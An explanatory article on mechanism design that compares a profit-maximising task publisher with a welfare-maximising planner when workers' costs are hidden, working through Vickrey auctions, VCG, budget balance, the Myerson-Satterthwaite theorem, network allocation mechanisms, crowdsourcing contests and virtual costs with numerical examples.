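# Designing incentives for profit or for social welfare when agents' utilities are hidden

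## What problem does a publisher face when it cannot see agents' utilities?

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that studies how to choose rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. Contract theory, a closely related field, studies the terms one party offers another when the second party knows things the first does not. Typically, someone wants a job done, and the people who could do it know what it would cost them but have good reason to hide it. The rule-maker cannot force them to tell the truth, so it can only set payments that make telling the truth, or acting in a way that amounts to it, their best option.

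Economists call the party that wants a job done the buyer or the principal. The usual name is "task publisher" in work on crowdsourcing (giving small jobs to many strangers online), crowdsensing (gathering measurements from people's phones) and federated learning (training one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners). In *A Tractable Truthful Profit Maximization Mechanism Design with Autonomous Agents*, Montazeri, Kebriaei and Araabi (2023) use the term for a party that announces a reward, collects the revenue from the agents' work and wants to maximize the revenue minus the reward. An agent may be a person, a firm or a program. A planner knows as little about the agents as a publisher does, but it cares about the total benefit, not who receives it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics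 prize, treats profit and social welfare as alternative goals for the same method.

### One task, two workers

Suppose a publisher has a single task that is worth v to it, and two workers could do it. Worker 1's cost is c₁ and worker 2's is c₂, where a worker's cost is everything it gives up to do the task, including time, effort and the other job it could have taken. Each cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and knowing one tells you nothing about the other.

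An agent's type is what it knows about its own cost, ability or taste that the publisher does not. In this example, the type is just the cost. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) assumes that everything except the types is public knowledge, and the same assumption applies here. In particular, the publisher knows the range of possible costs and how likely each is.

A worker that does the task for a payment p has utility p − c, and one that does not do it has utility 0. Utility rises one for one with payment, so a unit of payment is worth the same to a worker as to the publisher, and one can add their gains together. This assumption excludes workers that would pay to avoid a gamble, for instance, but nearly all the results about profit and welfare depend on it.

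Profit is the value of the work minus whatever the publisher pays. Social welfare is the value of the work minus the cost of doing it. To see how they are related, let worker 1 do the task and let the publisher pay p₁ to worker 1 and p₂ to worker 2, perhaps for turning up. Adding the publisher's profit to the two workers' utilities gives

(v − p₁ − p₂) + (p₁ − c₁) + p₂ = v − c₁.

Each payment appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. The size of the payments therefore matters to a planner only because it affects whether the right worker does the task.

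Now suppose everyone can see the costs. Take v = 1, c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.6. The planner hires worker 1, since that creates a surplus of 0.7 rather than 0.4, and is indifferent to how much worker 1 is paid as long as it is at least 0.3. The publisher also hires worker 1, but offers only 0.3, or slightly more, and keeps the remaining 0.7. In general, both hire the cheaper worker if its cost is below v, and otherwise hire nobody. The cheaper of the two costs averages 1/3, so with v = 1 the task creates an average surplus of 2/3, and a publisher that sees the costs keeps all of it.

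This is the full-information benchmark, and it holds well beyond two workers. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) studies a monopolist that sells goods of different quality. If the monopolist could see each customer's taste, it would sell each of them the quality that a competitive market would have supplied, but at a much higher price. So the profit motive alone does not make the publisher choose the wrong work.

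### What changes when the costs are hidden

Suppose the publisher cannot see the workers' costs, c₁ and c₂. It might ask both workers to report their costs, hire the one that reports the lower cost and pay it that amount. An honest worker would then make no profit, so both will overstate their costs.

*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) analyses an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. When N bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each one bids (N − 1)/N of its value. The same reasoning applies when two workers with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 compete to sell their labour, and the one who asks for less is hired and paid that amount. A worker with cost c then asks for (1 + c)/2, so a worker with cost 0.3 asks for 0.65 and a worker with cost 0.6 asks for 0.8.

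It is easy to check that neither can do better. Suppose the rival follows this formula, and a worker of cost c asks for what a worker of cost x would ask. It wins with probability 1 − x and then gains (1 + x)/2 − c, so its expected gain is

(1 − x) · ((1 + x)/2 − c),

which is largest at x = c. For c = 0.3 the gain is 0.245 at x = 0.3, and it drops to 0.225 if the worker bids like a type of 0.1 or of 0.5.

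The cheaper worker still gets the job, so the outcome is the one the planner wants, but the publisher earns less. With v = 1, it now pays 2/3 on average instead of 1/3, so its profit falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The lost 1/3 goes to the workers as information rent, the surplus an agent keeps because its type is hidden.

Another contest of the same kind won't lower the publisher's average payment. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved for a seller, by an argument that carries over to a buyer, that average payments depend only on who wins in each case and on what the worst-placed type earns. As long as the cheaper worker always gets the job and a worker of cost 1 earns nothing, every contest costs the publisher 2/3 on average. To pay less rent, the publisher has to change the work it assigns.

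The simplest case has only worker 1, with v = 1. An offer of 1 always succeeds but leaves the publisher with no profit. An offer of p succeeds with probability p and leaves 1 − p, so the expected profit is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The publisher then makes 1/4 on average, but the task goes undone half the time. The planner would have it done every time, because the cost never exceeds 1, so expected welfare drops from 1/2 to 3/8. If the publisher could see the cost, it would pay exactly that amount and the task would always get done.

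Bringing worker 2 back reduces the loss, since the task now goes undone only when both workers' costs are above the cap, but the publisher still has the same reason to set a cap. In effect, it decides whether to hire a worker based on the worker's virtual cost, which is the cost plus the rent that hiring the worker forces it to pay, while the planner considers only the cost.

Mussa and Rosen found the same incentive where the choice is not all or nothing. Their monopolist sells to keen and less keen buyers but cannot tell them apart, so it must keep the price of the better good low enough that keen buyers don't switch to the cheaper one. If it lowers the cheaper good's quality slightly below the efficient level, it loses almost nothing on the less keen buyers, because the last bit of quality cost about as much to make as they would pay for it. But the cheaper good is now less attractive to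 keen buyers, so the monopolist can raise their price by enough to more than cover the loss. Some cut in quality therefore always raises profit, and if there are few less keen buyers, it may be more profitable to stop serving them. Similarly, a publisher can ask high-cost workers for less work than would be efficient, so that low-cost workers gain less by posing as high-cost ones.

### The two constraints

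A publisher or planner designing the payments must satisfy two conditions. Suppose each worker reports a cost. Let q₁(c₁, c₂) be the probability that worker 1 gets the task when the reports are c₁ and c₂, and let p₁(c₁, c₂) be the payment to worker 1.

Individual rationality means that no agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. Myerson derives it from the fact that the designer cannot force anyone to join. In the example, worker 1's expected utility must be at least 0 for every cost it might have. A worker already knows its type when it decides whether to join, so a scheme that is good for workers on average may still lose those with high costs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1979 scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet for funding public goods. The scheme is fully efficient and balances its budget, but some people would rather stay out once they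 know their own type. It is therefore feasible only where participation is compulsory, which a government may be able to require but a publisher looking for volunteers cannot.

Incentive compatibility means that reporting its true type is an agent's best choice, and it comes in two strengths. In the dominant-strategy version honesty is best whatever the other agents report:

p₁(c₁, c₂) − c₁·q₁(c₁, c₂) ≥ p₁(x, c₂) − c₁·q₁(x, c₂)

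for every true cost c₁, every false report x and every report c₂ from the other worker. In the Bayesian version the inequality only has to hold on average over c₂, with the other worker reporting honestly.

Suppose the publisher in the padding contest builds the padding into its own rule, hiring the worker with the lower report and paying (1 + report)/2. By the calculation above, honesty is now best on average, so the rule is Bayesian incentive compatible. But honesty is not a dominant strategy. If worker 1, with a cost of 0.3, learns that worker 2 has reported 0.9, it collects 0.65 if it tells the truth and 0.945 if it reports 0.89. Honesty becomes dominant if the publisher pays the winner the loser's report, since the winner's own report then has no effect on its payment.

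More schemes pass the Bayesian test, so it can be more useful to a designer, but it requires workers to have roughly correct beliefs about each other.

### Direct and indirect mechanisms

In a direct mechanism, agents report their types, and a rule sets work and payment. In an indirect mechanism, they bid, demand something, or choose how much to work, without stating a type. The original padding contest is indirect because the figures workers name are treated as bids, not costs. Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) give English, Japanese and Dutch auctions as examples of indirect mechanisms. In a Dutch auction, which flower wholesalers in the Netherlands use, the price falls until someone buys the lot. A publisher could do the reverse and raise its offer until a worker accepts.

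There is no limit to the indirect mechanisms a publisher could invent, but to find the best outcome it only needs to search the incentive-compatible direct mechanisms. By the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism there is an incentive-compatible direct mechanism with the same outcome.

To prove this, take any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which an agent of type t sends the message m(t), such as a bid, a demand or an amount of work. Now build a direct mechanism in which each agent reports a type and the designer sends the matching message on its behalf. If everybody is honest, the outcome is the same as before. If an agent of type t reported another type s while the others stayed honest, the outcome would be the same as if it had sent m(s) in the original mechanism. The agent could already have sent m(s) there, and in equilibrium doing so was no better than sending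 m(t). So honesty is an equilibrium. Since all utilities are unchanged, anyone who was willing to take part before still is. Myerson remarks that an agent who could gain by lying to the designer could already have gained by "lying to himself" in the original game. Nisan and Ronen's proof works the same way, with dominant strategies in place of an equilibrium.

The problem is now well defined. The publisher chooses the functions q and p to maximise the average of

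v(q₁ + q₂) − p₁ − p₂,

and the planner chooses them to maximise the average of

v(q₁ + q₂) − c₁q₁ − c₂q₂.

Both work under the same two constraints.

The principle guarantees that the direct mechanism has an honest equilibrium, but worse equilibria may exist beside it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a 1989 result that the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller both name prices, has infinitely many equilibria, with welfare ranging from the best attainable down to zero. Researchers use direct mechanisms to find the optimum, then look for a more natural mechanism that achieves it in practice. The direct version of the padding contest, for example, has the even spread of costs written into its payment formula, whereas a publisher who doesn't know the spread could still run the contest itself.

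### Where the theory came from

The early work was about welfare. Vickrey began with a state agency that buys a good from all its producers and sells it to all its users. The agency needs honest reports of supply and demand to set the right quantities. Vickrey found payments that would elicit such reports, but doubted that the payments would ever be worth the public money. He was more hopeful about single contracts let by sealed bids, and proposed paying the winner the second-lowest bid. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, designed charges for a shared good under which nobody gains by understating how much they want it. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a conglomerate whose head relies on messages from division managers, who may profit by sending false ones. He found pay rules that make accurate messages and sound decisions the managers' best choice, and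 the head needs no extra information to apply them.

Work on hidden types grew out of the study of taxation. In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) considered a government that wants to maximise welfare and knows how skill is distributed in the population. It cannot see each person's skill, so it taxes income as the best available sign of skill. A tax that took away every advantage of the skilled would stop them working. Mirrlees assumed that nobody could emigrate, so the government could ignore individual rationality. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1996), his solution contained the beginnings of the revelation principle, whose first version Allan Gibbard stated in 1973.

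Mussa and Rosen then replaced the government with a profit-seeker, and in 1981 Myerson found the auction that earns a seller the most among all possible selling procedures, which sometimes does not sell to the highest bidder. A year later David Baron and Myerson applied the method to a regulator that cannot see a monopolist's production costs. Like the publisher, the regulator pays for work of unknown cost, and it must weigh the rent it leaves the firm against the output it wants.

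## How does a planner get the work done efficiently?

A planner wants the cheaper of the two workers to do the task whenever the task is worth more than it costs, and Vickrey's rule for sealed tenders achieves this. The worker with the lower report does the task and is paid the amount the other worker reported.

### Paying the second-lowest report

Let worker 1 have cost c and report x, and let worker 2 report r. If x is below r, worker 1 does the task, is paid r, and gains r − c. If x is above r, it gains nothing. Its report affects whether it gets the task but does not affect the price. Worker 1 wants the task at that price exactly when r is above c, and reporting x = c gets it the task in exactly those cases.

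If worker 1 exaggerates its cost, it can lose a job that would have been profitable. For example, if its cost is 0.3 but it reports 0.5, it misses a gain of 0.1 when worker 2 reports 0.4. If it understates its cost, it can win a job at a loss. If it reports 0.1 and worker 2 reports 0.2, it is paid 0.2 and loses 0.1. The argument holds whatever worker 2 reports, so honesty is a dominant strategy and worker 1 needs no opinion about worker 2's cost.

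Some tasks are not worth doing, and the planner can allow for this by treating v as one more bid. Nobody works unless a report comes in below v, and the winner receives r or v, whichever is lower. The proof still works with that lower figure in place of r. (A publisher after profit would set its reserve below v.)

With v = 1 and costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, average welfare is 2/3, with 1/3 going to the publisher and 1/3 to the workers. The padding contest produces the same averages, but only if the workers guess correctly about each other.

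That difference matters most when the bidders are strangers. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, study blockchain protocols that buy computing work from anyone who offers it. They require dominant strategies whenever costs are private, because bidders would otherwise lack the information to decide what to bid. They also warn that if a protocol always hires the cheapest worker, the others may leave, and the remaining worker can then charge monopoly prices, or fail with nobody to replace it.

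For work that can be split, their remedy is to give each bidder a share proportional to its bid raised to the power −α. With a suitable payment formula, bidding one's true cost remains a dominant strategy. If α = 2, workers with costs of 0.3 and 0.6 get 80% and 20% of the work, and the total cost is 0.36, compared with 0.30 if the cheaper worker did everything. A planner that expects to need both workers next year might accept the higher cost. However, a supplier can gain by bidding under several names.

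### Paying each agent for what it adds

Vickrey's rule is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, or VCG, which works for any number of agents and tasks. Every agent reports its costs, and the planner picks the assignment with the highest welfare according to the reports. It then pays each agent i

(value of the work − the other agents' costs) − (the highest welfare attainable without i).

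Agent i's utility is this payment minus its own cost. This equals the welfare of the chosen assignment, counted at i's true cost, minus the welfare attainable without i. Agent i's report cannot affect the welfare attainable without it. If i reports honestly, the planner maximises the welfare of the chosen assignment at i's true cost, so lying cannot increase i's utility. An honest agent's utility is the amount its presence adds to total welfare, which is never negative because the planner could always leave the agent idle.

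When one task is worth 1 and workers 1 and 2 have costs of 0.3 and 0.6, worker 1 does it and receives (1 − 0) − (1 − 0.6) = 0.6, which is Vickrey's price. Worker 2 receives (1 − 0.3) − (1 − 0.3) = 0. If there is also a second task worth 1 and a third worker with a cost of 0.9, and each worker can do at most one task, workers 1 and 2 get the jobs. Worker 1 receives (2 − 0.6) − (2 − 0.6 − 0.9) = 0.9, and worker 2 receives (2 − 0.3) − (2 − 0.3 − 0.9) = 0.9. Both payments equal the cost of worker 3, who would replace either of them.

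### When the payments exceed the value

VCG does not necessarily balance the budget, which Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, calls "the catch". Suppose a project is worth 1 and needs two workers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. The planner wants it to go ahead because it creates a surplus of 0.7. If either worker is missing, there is no project and welfare is 0. Worker 1 receives (1 − 0.2) − 0 = 0.8, and worker 2 receives (1 − 0.1) − 0 = 0.9. The payments total 1.7 for a project worth 1, leaving a deficit of 0.7.

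Each worker is indispensable, so each one's contribution is the whole surplus of 0.7, and the scheme hands out that surplus twice. With n indispensable workers, it would hand out the surplus n times, leaving a deficit of n − 1 times the surplus. Competition kept the payment down in the one-task auction because the loser could have replaced the winner.

An entry fee that does not depend on the report leaves honesty dominant, but it would keep some workers away. Suppose again that each cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A worker with cost c expects to gain (1 − c)²/2, so even a small fee would deter one whose cost is close to 1. Averaged over all costs, each worker expects 1/6, or 1/3 for the two together. The project creates only 1/6 on average, because it is worth doing only when the costs sum to less than 1, so somebody outside has to provide the other 1/6.

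### Balancing the budget on average beliefs

The shortfall comes from paying each worker according to what the others actually report. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that dominant-strategy schemes generally leave the central agency with this kind of budget problem, and then bring in the agents' beliefs about each other. Their expected-externality mechanism pays each agent the effect of its report on everyone else (its externality), averaged over the others' possible types. Because this payment doesn't depend on the others' actual reports, the others can fund it among themselves without distorting anyone's incentives.

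In the two-worker project, a report of x means that the work goes ahead if the other worker's cost is below 1 − x. The project's value minus the other worker's cost then averages (1 − x²)/2, counting a cancelled project as 0, and that is what the reporting worker receives. A worker with true cost c who reports x expects

(1 − x²)/2 − c·(1 − x),

which is largest at x = c. Honesty is best on average, though no longer against every possible rival.

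If the publisher makes these payments and charges each worker a fee of 1/12, it breaks even on average. With costs of 0.1 and 0.2, the workers receive about 0.41 and 0.40 after the fee, and the publisher keeps about 0.19 of the project's value. The budget always balances because whatever one party pays, another receives. However, each worker's payment depends only on that worker's own report, so the publisher pays the workers even when the project does not go ahead.

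A worker that doesn't yet know its cost expects to gain 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, so it would sign up. Once it knows its cost, it stays only if (1 − c)²/2 is at least 1/12, so its cost must be at most about 0.59. The mechanism therefore suits partners who sign a contract before learning their costs, as well as the compulsory schemes already mentioned. It also requires everyone to know the distribution of costs. Independent costs are enough for it to work, because they satisfy d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's condition on beliefs.

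### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

No scheme can avoid this trade-off in the two-worker project. Under every efficient scheme, the project goes ahead in the same cases, so by Myerson's result on average payments, the workers' expected gains must total at least 1/3 if no type is to lose by joining. The project creates only 1/6 on average, so an efficient scheme needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6.

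The project is really a trade. If worker 1 owned it, worker 2's labour would be worth 1 − c₁ to worker 1, and would cost worker 2 c₂. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the general result for one buyer and one seller of a single object. It has these conditions:

- The buyer's value and the seller's value are independent, and each party knows only its own.
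- Each value has a continuous, positive probability density over an interval, as Ohio State University's lecture notes on the paper set out.
- The two intervals overlap, so that sometimes trade is worthwhile and sometimes it is not.
- Utility rises one for one with money.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can simultaneously ensure that trade happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does, that honesty is an equilibrium, that no type of either party is worse off for joining, and that no outside subsidy is needed. The theorem assumes only Bayesian incentive compatibility, which is weaker than the dominant-strategy form, so requiring dominant strategies would not help.

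A planner without a subsidy can still use the best scheme that pays for itself, which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed how to calculate for a wide class of cases. In the two-worker project with evenly spread costs, the work goes ahead under this scheme only when the costs sum to 3/4 or less, so the planner sometimes turns down worthwhile work even though it wants no profit. The project creates 9/64 on average, about 84% of the efficient 1/6, and all of it goes to the workers.

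Each condition matters. If the project were worth 2, it would always be worth doing, and paying each worker 1 would be enough to get it done. The result also depends on the positive densities. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 0.6 and the buyer's value is 0.4 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. They trade unless the reported cost is 0.6 and the reported value is 0.4. The price is 0.4 if both report their low figure, 0.6 if both report their high one, and 0.5 if the seller reports 0 and the buyer reports 1. Because each trader has only two possible types, the rule has to deter only one lie from each. Neither can gain by lying, neither loses by joining, and the trade is always efficient.

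Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption about money. They find that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are risk-averse enough (realistic levels can be enough) or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough. This is a serious qualification for deals between individuals, but it matters less for a large firm buying small tasks, which has little reason to fear any single loss.

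Gresik and Satterthwaite, in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, also show that the expected inefficiency of the best mechanism shrinks as the number of traders grows. With a shared good that everyone must help pay for, however, a larger group makes the problem worse. A project that needs all its workers is closer to the shared good. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, takes the original theorem as showing that hidden information is a basic cost of doing business, and studies deals over several assets at once, such as patent portfolios.

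### An indirect mechanism for sharing a network

A practical drawback of VCG is that an agent whose type is a whole curve, showing how much it values each possible amount of something, must report the entire curve. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2013), in *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet*, designed an indirect mechanism that needs only a few numbers from each agent. The agents are internet users who share links of limited capacity, so they want a resource instead of selling their labour. The mechanism divides the capacity to give the greatest total value, even though the planner cannot see how much anyone values speed.

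*Distributed Mechanism Design for Network Resource Allocation Problems* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2019) gives an example with three users sharing one link of capacity 1. User i values a share xᵢ at i·ln(xᵢ), so user 3 cares three times as much about its share as user 1. Total value is highest when the marginal value of capacity, i/xᵢ, is the same for every user. The best shares are therefore 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, with a common marginal value of 6. The planner does not know the users' value functions and has to reach these shares through messages.

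Each user sends a message with a demand yᵢ and a price pᵢ, which is what the user thinks everyone should pay per unit of capacity. On a larger network, the user quotes a price for each link it uses.

The planner allocates capacity by scaling the demands to fit the link, so user i gets yᵢ/(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). Demands of 1, 2 and 3 give shares of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, as do demands of 10, 20 and 30. With several links, the planner scales everyone's demands by the same factor until the tightest link is full, so no link is overloaded whatever the users demand.

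**The taxes.** Let p̄ be the average price that the other users quote. User i pays

p̄·xᵢ + (pᵢ − p̄)² + η·p̄·(pᵢ − p̄)·(unused capacity),

where η is a small positive number. The charge p̄·xᵢ makes the user pay for its share at a price that others have set, so it cannot make its own capacity cheaper by quoting a low price. The squared term penalises disagreement, and the last term rewards users for quoting a lower price on a link that is not full.

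In a Nash equilibrium, no user can gain by changing its own message while the others keep theirs. Sinha and Anastasopoulos prove that every Nash equilibrium is efficient by ruling out all the others in turn:

1. Everyone quotes the same price. If the quotes differed, some user's would be above the average of the rest. By lowering its quote to that average, it would save the squared penalty and would not pay more in any other way.
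2. A link with spare capacity has a price of zero. If the price were positive, a user could shade its quote by a tiny amount e. The penalty for disagreeing would be e², while the saving from the last term would be proportional to e, so for a small enough e the user would come out ahead.
3. Each user's marginal value equals the price it pays. A user's share rises with its demand. If more capacity were worth more to it than the price, it would demand more, and if less, it would demand less. A user that gets nothing must value its first sliver at no more than the price.
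4. These conditions, together with the capacity limits, are exactly the ones that define the welfare maximum. Each user's value curve flattens as its share grows, so only one allocation satisfies them.

In the example, i/xᵢ = p for every user and the shares must sum to 1, so p = 6 and the users pay 1, 2 and 3. If every user quotes 6 and demands their share, nobody can do better by changing their quote or demand, so this is an equilibrium. There are infinitely many equilibria, since the demands can be scaled up or down together, but they all give the same shares. Nobody loses by taking part, because a user can quote the going price, demand nothing and pay nothing.

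The design depends on details such as how it treats a user who is the only one to demand capacity. Under plain scaling, that user would get the whole link however little they asked for, which would create extra, inefficient equilibria. The planner instead gives a lone user with demand y only y/(y + 1) of the link. This leaves some capacity unused, and the price-cutting argument then rules out the inefficient equilibria. Sinha and Anastasopoulos also found that Kakhbod and Teneketzis's earlier mechanism for the same problem does not work. It punished infeasible demands with large fines, which made users' utilities jump at the capacity limit, where the proof requires them to change smoothly.

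The 6 that the users pay goes to the link's owner. In a second version the users own the link together, and the planner returns the money through rebates, with each user's rebate depending on the other users' messages. The taxes then sum to zero in equilibrium, so the mechanism is efficient, balanced and voluntary. This is compatible with the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem because a Nash equilibrium of a one-off game normally assumes that the users know each other's value curves, while the theorem assumes that they don't.

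Sinha and Anastasopoulos admit in a footnote that this is "a serious problem" for their whole line of research, since the planner's difficulty was that users' utility curves are private. In *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints* (2018), they defend the approach by treating the equilibrium as the end point of a learning process. Users repeatedly send messages, see their shares and taxes, and adjust until nobody wants to change. This is why they wanted allocations to respect the capacity limits in every round, not just at the end.

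It is less clear whether users would reach the equilibrium. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos had a procedure that is guaranteed to reach it only in a modified version of their model, and wrote that it is not clear whether such a procedure exists in general. There was also no procedure that both converges and gives users no reason to manipulate it. A user who thinks ahead might send a misleading demand early on to influence what the others learn.

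Their own mechanism instead requires users to relay each other's demands. No central planner collects the messages, and each user communicates only with its neighbours in a message network. In the three-user example, user 1 hears from users 2 and 3, who do not hear from each other. User 1 therefore tells user 2 what user 3 has demanded, tells user 3 what user 2 has demanded, and pays a penalty if it gets the figures wrong. The total number of messages grows in proportion to the number of users.

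### A contest run for everyone's benefit

Clients on sites such as 99designs and Topcoder often ask many people for the same logo or software and reward only the best entry. Most earlier research on these contests studied how to get the best work at the lowest price. *Efficient Crowdsourcing Contests* (Cavallo and Jain, 2012) instead works out which contest a planner would hold, counting the effort spent on losing entries as a loss.

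With enough time, a planner would order one entry at a time and stop when the latest was good enough. Simultaneous entries make sense only if quality is uncertain and there is a deadline. In Cavallo and Jain's main example, equally skilled workers each choose an effort between 0 and 1. The quality of an entry, measured by its worth to the publisher, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and v times the effort. Only the publisher knows v. Cavallo and Jain prove that it is efficient for each worker to make either full effort or none. With m workers at full effort, the best entry is worth v·m/(m + 1) on average, and the effort costs m in total. The m-th worker therefore adds v/(m(m + 1)) on average, at a cost of 1.

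If v = 8 and three workers are available, the first adds 4, the second adds 4/3 and the third would add only 2/3, so the planner wants two. The publisher reports v and pays an amount equal to the total effort the planner requests, which is 2. Its profit is then the value of the best entry minus the cost of all the effort. This equals total welfare, so the publisher has no reason to misreport v.

The planner cannot see effort, so it pays for results. Each of the two workers receives 1 for the effort it should make, minus 4/3, the average amount by which a second entry improves the best one. The winner also receives a bonus equal to the gap in value between its entry and the runner-up. If the entries turn out to be worth 3 and 5, the loser pays 1/3 and the winner receives 5/3. The bonus is worth 4/3 to each worker on average, so a worker breaks even if it makes the full effort and does worse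 if it slacks. Unlike in a winner-takes-all contest, the planner sets a payment for every worker it recruits, but the loser may owe the planner money. Workers who dislike risk would probably refuse such terms.

On average, the publisher gets the entire surplus, 16/3 − 2 = 10/3. The planner can share some of it with the workers if it knows a minimum for v. If that minimum is 5, a publisher with v = 5 makes 1.5 on average. The planner can charge the publisher that amount as a fixed fee and give each of the three workers 0.5 without changing anyone's incentives.

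The solution fails when workers' skills are private. Cavallo and Jain show this by turning a trade into a contest. A single worker with skill s must spend effort 1 − s to produce the entry, so the worker's private skill determines the cost of the entry, which corresponds to a seller's private cost in the trade. An efficient, voluntary and balanced contest would therefore solve the trading problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unsolvable.

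Cavallo and Jain have the workers commit before they learn what the job is, and so before they know how good they will be at it. The contest can then be efficient, and the budget has to balance and the workers have to at least break even only on average. In one of their examples, v is 10 and two workers each have an even chance of being skilled or useless. Only the second turns out to be skilled, and produces an entry worth 6. The publisher pays 2.5, the useless worker receives 2.4 for doing nothing, and the skilled one receives 3.4. The planner is 3.3 short on this contest and has to make up the difference on others.

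## Whom does a profit-maximising publisher hire, and at what price?

Unlike a planner, a publisher counts every payment to workers as a loss, and it can reduce their rent only by changing who gets the work. Myerson found the most profitable allocation for a seller facing bidders, and the same argument applies to a buyer of work with the signs reversed.

### From hiring chances to payments

Take worker 1, whose cost c lies between 0 and 1. Let Q(c) be its chance of getting the task if it reports c, and P(c) its expected payment, both averaged over the costs worker 2 might have. An honest worker's expected surplus is

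U(c) = P(c) − c·Q(c).

Now compare two possible costs, a lower one a and a higher one b. A worker with cost a that poses as one with cost b gets b's surplus, plus a saving of b − a whenever it does the task, which makes U(b) + (b − a)·Q(b). Honesty must pay at least as well. A worker with cost b that poses as a gets U(a) − (b − a)·Q(a), and honesty must match that too. Together the two conditions give

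(b − a)·Q(b) ≤ U(a) − U(b) ≤ (b − a)·Q(a).

Comparing the two ends shows that Q(b) cannot exceed Q(a), so an expensive worker can never have a better chance of getting the task than a cheap one, whatever the publisher prefers.

The middle term settles the money. As a and b move closer together, both ends approach the same value, so surplus falls at the rate Q(c) as cost rises. A worker's surplus is therefore U(1), the surplus of a worker with the highest possible cost, plus all the hiring chances between its own cost and 1:

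U(c) = U(1) + ∫ Q(z) dz, with z running from c to 1.

The expected payment P(c) is this surplus plus c·Q(c). Once the publisher has chosen Q, it has only U(1) left to choose. Individual rationality rules out a negative U(1), so a profit-maximising publisher sets it to 0. Myerson also proved the converse, that if the chance of being hired never rises with cost, these payments make honest reporting an equilibrium and no agent loses by joining.

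Vickrey's auction without a reserve price is an easy check. The cheaper worker always wins, so Q(c) = 1 − c, and a worker with cost 0.3 has an expected profit of 0.7²/2 = 0.245, the same as in the padding contest.

### Virtual cost

Let F(c) be the probability that a worker's cost is c or lower, and f(c) the density of costs at c, meaning how thickly they cluster there. Suppose the publisher gives workers with costs close to z a slightly better chance of the task. For each extra hire it must cover the cost, z. But every worker cheaper than z could pose as one of these workers, so the publisher must raise the surplus of all the cheaper ones too, and it gets no extra work from them in return. There are F(z) cheaper workers for every f(z) at z, so an extra hire costs the publisher

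z + F(z)/f(z).

This is the virtual cost. The symbols lead to the same place. In the sum of surpluses over all types, the hiring chance Q(z) counts once for each type cheaper than z. The average surplus is therefore the integral of Q(z)·F(z), which is the same as the average of Q(c)·F(c)/f(c). Adding the cost of the work itself gives

average payment = average of (c + F(c)/f(c))·Q(c).

When costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(c) = c and f(c) = 1, so the virtual cost is 2c. In Vickrey's auction the average of 2c·(1 − c) is 1/3 for each worker, or 2/3 for both together, which matches the earlier figure.

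*The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) recognised that Myerson's formula is a monopolist's marginal revenue. A monopolist that lowers its price to sell one more unit also earns less on the units it was already selling. Similarly, a publisher faces the same problem as a lone employer. If it offers a wage w to many workers with evenly spread costs, a fraction w of them accept and the wage bill is w². One more hire adds 2w to the bill, of which w goes to the new worker and w to raises for those who would have accepted slightly less.

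### The reserve, and what it does to welfare

On average, the publisher's payment equals the virtual cost of the worker it hires, so its average profit is v minus that virtual cost. It should therefore hire the worker with the lowest virtual cost, or nobody if that virtual cost exceeds v. The publisher pays the winner the highest cost the winner could have reported and still won, so workers have a dominant strategy of reporting their true costs, as in Vickrey's auction. *Emergent Cooperation for Energy-efficient Connectivity via Wireless Power Transfer* (2024) uses the same rule for a buyer's auction in a wireless network.

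With v = 1 and evenly spread costs, the publisher hires only if 2c is at most 1, so its reserve is 1/2. Alaei, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions*, derive this by treating the publisher as a seller of the job. A worker paid p for a task worth 1 has in effect bought, for 1 − p, a job worth 1 − c to it. With one worker, the publisher offers 1/2, as already worked out. With several, the worker with the lowest cost gets the job if that cost is below 1/2, and is paid the second-lowest cost or 1/2, whichever is lower.

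If the workers' costs are 0.3 and 0.6, both designers hire worker 1, but the planner pays 0.6 and the publisher pays 0.5. If the costs are 0.6 and 0.8, the planner hires worker 1 for 0.8, creating a surplus of 0.4, while the publisher hires nobody.

| Two workers, v = 1 | Planner | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payment on offer | 1 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the task goes undone | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average payment | 2/3 | 1/3 |
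| Average profit | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Workers' average surplus | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Average welfare | 2/3 | 7/12 |

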